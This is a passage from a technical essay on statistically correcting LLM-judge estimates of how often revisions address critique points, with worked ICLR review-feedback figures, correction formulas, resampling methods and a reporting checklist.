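Suppose the kettle company also revises a web page about the recall. The notice addresses two of its four checkable points, and the web page addresses its only point. The rate is 60% when averaged over points (three of five) and 75% when averaged over revisions (the mean of 50% and 100%).

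The average over points and the average over reviewers differ when revisers address a larger share of short critiques than of long ones, or the reverse. ICLR reviewers who received fewer items tended to use a larger share of them, which is why the average over reviewers is higher. Some reviews received 17 items and others only one, so averaging over points gives some reviewers 17 times the weight of others.

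*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (Broska and Howes, 2026) treats the average over points and the average over revisions as different quantities, so neither approximates the other. The first suits questions about the critic's comments, and the second suits questions about the revisers. A benchmark with critiques of very different lengths should report both, because a few long critiques can dominate the average over points.

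A third option is the share of revisions that address every point, which was 44% in the study by Yen and colleagues. This is the strictest of the three, and it makes sense for a document like a recall notice, which shouldn't go out with a known fault.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

All the ICLR rates rely on a model judge that sometimes passes feedback the reviewer didn't use. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of addressed points that it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of unaddressed points that it fails.

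The judge's yeses come from two places: addressed points it correctly passes and unaddressed points it wrongly passes. Therefore:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the ICLR judge, both properties come from the 222 hand-labeled items. The judge passed 130 of the 132 incorporated items, a sensitivity of 98.5%, and failed 77 of the other 90, a specificity of 85.6%. The corrected rate is:

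(0.667 + 0.856 − 1) / (0.985 + 0.856 − 1) = 0.622

So reviewers who updated probably used about 62% of their feedback, or about 11,400 items rather than the reported 12,222. At that rate, the judge would correctly pass about 11,220 of the 11,400 items and wrongly pass about 1,000 of the remaining 6,900, for a total that roughly matches the reported count.

The paper's false positive rate of 5.9% is a share of all 222 items. Mistaking it for a share of the unincorporated items gives a specificity of 94.1% and a corrected rate of 66%. Changing the ten labels that Thakkar and colleagues later judged wrong gives 64.6%, which is probably a little high because they rechecked only the disagreements.

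The formula applies only to verdicts that the judge gave. Applying it to the updated reviews and then dividing the corrected count by all 69,836 items gives 16.3%. Applying it to the overall rate of 17.5% would give 3.6%, which is far too low, because the judge never saw the feedback on unchanged reviews and so couldn't have wrongly passed any of it.

An imperfect judge's raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues show. The ICLR judge's errors would cancel out if reviewers had used about 90% of the feedback, and above that level its raw rate would be too low. The same judge would therefore make a poor reviser and an excellent one look more alike than they are. If its error rates are the same for both revisers, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.84 for this judge.

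That quantity, known as Youden's J, is also the denominator of the correction. When J is close to 0, the judge barely distinguishes addressed points from unaddressed ones, and dividing by J turns small errors into large ones.

The formula can't correct the finding that 89% of reviewers used at least one item, because a single false positive is enough to count a reviewer as having used one. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a reviewer who received four items and used none has a 46% chance of being miscounted this way. To correct the figure, someone would have to check whole reviews by hand. The share of revisions that address every point has the opposite problem, because a single false negative is enough to exclude a revision.

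### When one correction doesn't fit both systems

Evaluators usually want to compare two revisers. Error rates measured once for the judge can't be used for both revisers if the judge is more lenient to one of them, as a judge with a length bias would be.

In the earlier example of length bias, two models each address half of their points, but the judge's false positive rate is 18% for long revisions and 6% for short ones, so the observed rates are 56.5% and 50.5%. Correcting both with the average false positive rate gives 53.6% and 46.4%, which widens the false gap from 6 points to more than 7. Using each model's own error rates gives 50% for both.

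Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case in real data. The judge, Mistral Large, graded biology answers by two small models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
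| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Correcting the results for Qwen and Gemma with the same judge error rates made a wrong estimate worse, and its interval was still misleadingly narrow. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model fixed the misleading precision, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

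Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between them. A large difference is a good warning sign, but a small one doesn't prove that the systems can safely share a correction. On math questions, the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models actually performed about equally well.

A good overall accuracy figure doesn't rule out this problem. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flagged unsupported claims in answers about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. Its F1 score was 0.916 overall, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the prompt. On 300 matched cases, the scorer's results differed by 9.3 points between two of the prompts, while the results from the reference rater (also a language model)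 differed by only 2.3.

The error in a system's reported rate is the share of all its points that the judge wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails. The error in the observed gap between two systems is the difference between their errors. The gap can be wrong even if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems, because a system with more unaddressed points gives the judge more chances to pass one by mistake.

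Separate corrections need many human labels. Crayton tried separate corrections with 48 labeled responses per prompt and got a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. When the reference rater labeled the 300 matched cases directly, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. When two revisers are close, human raters are therefore best used to judge both revisers' answers to the same critique points.

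The same caution applies to every new model that joins a benchmark. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades, because judges inflate some models' accuracy more than others'. (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested judges on questions with known answers, where they underrated models more accurate than themselves.)

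### Points that share a revision

The corrected rate is uncertain for two reasons: the judge saw a limited number of points, and the evaluator estimated its error rates from an even smaller number. Lee, Zeng and colleagues combine both in one formula:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/u + t² × a(1 − a)/d] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n points, and t is the corrected rate. The sensitivity a comes from d hand-labeled addressed points, and the specificity b from u unaddressed ones. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of t. (For small samples, they add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts.)

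For the ICLR figures, this gives 62.2% plus or minus 3.7 points. About 95% of the variance comes from the 222 hand-labeled items. Running the judge on ten times as many reviews would barely narrow the interval, while labeling four times as many items by hand would almost halve it.

The formula assumes that every point is independent, which is rarely true of points from the same revision, because how many are addressed depends on whether the writer was careful or hurried. In the extreme case, each of 100 revisions addresses either all ten of its points or none. If 60% of the points are addressed, treating all 1,000 as independent gives an interval of plus or minus 3 percentage points. But there are only 100 independent outcomes, so the correct interval is nearly plus or minus 10 percentage points.

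The usual remedy is to resample whole revisions:

1. Draw revisions at random from the data, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the points of each revision drawn, and compute the rate.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If revisions fall into larger groups, such as several revisions from the same task, the evaluator should resample the groups instead of individual revisions. Yen and colleagues resampled tasks because their 842 revisions came from only about 100 tasks, with several models and attempts on each. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep both models' results on a task together when resampling.

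Resampling can also include uncertainty about the judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to give 65,704 verdicts on whether pairs of review comments made a similar point. Each of 10,000 resampling rounds drew 82 papers and computed the judge's raw rate. The round then drew new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the uncertainty from having only 164 hand-labeled pairs, and applied the correction formula. The procedure still assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every kind of pair.

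Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many small evaluations and found that most resampling methods give intervals that are too narrow when there are fewer than 100 items. When an evaluator resamples whole revisions, that threshold presumably applies to the number of revisions, and the ICLR hand-labeled set covers only 63 reviews. Its true interval is therefore wider than plus or minus 3.7 points, but we can't say by how much without knowing whether the judge's errors cluster in particular reviews.

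### Combining a few human verdicts with many model verdicts

Another way to correct the judge skips sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's rate on the full set and subtracts its average error on a random sample that people have also rated:

estimated rate = judge's rate on all points − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

In the ICLR sample, the judge passed 143 of the 222 items and people passed 132, so the judge's rate was 5.0 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 66.7% leaves 61.8%.

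These are the results of each method on the same data, treating the items as independent:

| Method | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 66.7% | 66.0% to 67.4% |
| 222 human verdicts alone | 59.5% | 53.0% to 65.9% |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | 62.2% | 58.5% to 65.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 61.8% | 58.3% to 65.2% |

The estimate from the judge alone has by far the narrowest interval, which lies entirely above the other three. It precisely estimates how often the judge returns a yes verdict, not how often revisions address the critique's points.

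Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, also chooses how much weight to give the judge. A useless judge gets almost none, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human verdicts. In Fiedler's biology example, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated a lead of 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8.

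One advantage of the older formula, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues show, is that it still works when the human sample contains a different mix of addressed and unaddressed points from the full set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. That condition probably fails if an evaluator measures the judge on planted errors and then corrects its verdicts on real feedback, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found much lower agreement with people on real feedback than on planted errors.

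If the evaluator used the judge's verdicts to select the sample for human review, say 100 yeses and 100 noes, neither formula works without weights. It is simpler to multiply the judge's share of yeses by the fraction that people confirmed, then add its share of noes multiplied by the fraction that people overturned. In the ICLR data, people confirmed 130 of 143 yeses and overturned 2 of 79 noes, which gives a rate of 61.5%.

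#### How many human verdicts it takes

Arawjo gives a formula for how many human verdicts the combined estimate is worth:

effective number = h / [1 − r² × (1 − h/N)]

Here h is the number of human verdicts, N is the total number of points, and r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the ICLR judge, r² is about 0.74, so the 222 human verdicts combined with the judge's are as informative as about 830 human verdicts alone. Arawjo suggests aiming for an r² of at least 0.4, where the gain is around 50%, and not using the judge if r² is below 0.2.

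*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that correction can save at most half the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the systems it grades. This limit matters most for technical critiques, where the judge may be unable to tell a correct repair from a wrong one. Adding more judges is unlikely to help, because they tend to make mistakes on the same items. In the same paper, a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

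Arawjo also says the evaluator should randomly choose at least 30 points from each system for people to rate, and never use those points to improve the judge's prompt. When the systems answer the same critiques, people should rate the same points for all of them. The evaluator must correct the rate even when the judge agrees closely with people.

One of Arawjo's examples shows why. Six model judges graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average scores agreed reasonably well with human scores (a weighted kappa of 0.66 on the sample). A standard test on the judges' scores found a highly significant difference between topics. The human scores for all the essays showed no significant difference, and neither did the corrected analysis, which used only 30 human-rated essays per topic.

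In a simulated example, a prompt that made answers shorter also improved them by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale, but the judge missed the improvement because it scored longer answers higher. Correcting the judge's scores with 15 human ratings per version gave an estimated improvement of 1.4 points, and did not require knowing that length was the problem. But over repeated random draws, the correction changed the conclusion only 63% of the time, so 15 ratings are too few to rely on.

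Human verdicts from the same revision give overlapping information about the judge. Broska and Howes derived confidence intervals that account for this overlap, even when people rated only some of the points in a revision. When they applied the standard method to grouped television footage, its "95%" intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. An evaluator will usually learn more from rating two points in each of 50 revisions than from rating ten points in each of ten, but will have to read five times as many texts.

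### What to publish with the rate

Arawjo and Fiedler both offer reporting checklists for model judges. Adapted to critique points, they suggest that a report should include:

- the number of revisions, points and addressed points, with the rules for dropping invalid points and counting partial fixes
- which revisions the rate covers, such as all of them or only those that changed
- whether the rate averages over points or over revisions
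- the judge's exact model version, settings and prompt
- how the evaluator chose the human-rated points, who rated them, and how well the raters agreed
- a two-by-two table of human and model verdicts for each system compared
- the raw rate, the corrected rate and the method of correction
- the interval, and whether it comes from resampling points, revisions or tasks

Counts are more useful than percentages because readers can compute other rates from them. Readers can see the mismatch between 17.7% and 17.5% only because Thakkar and colleagues published both totals. Releasing one row per point, with its verdict and a label for the revision, is even more useful because others can then change the averaging or the threshold and resample the revisions.

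A reproducible report of the ICLR trial's rate would take three sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged that reviewers had incorporated 12,222 (66.7%) of 18,322 feedback items on 5,031 updated reviews. On 222 hand-labeled items from 63 randomly chosen updated reviews, it marked as incorporated 130 of the 132 items labeled incorporated and 13 of the other 90. Corrected for these errors, the rate is 62%, with a 95% interval of 58% to 66% that doesn't account for some items coming from the same review.
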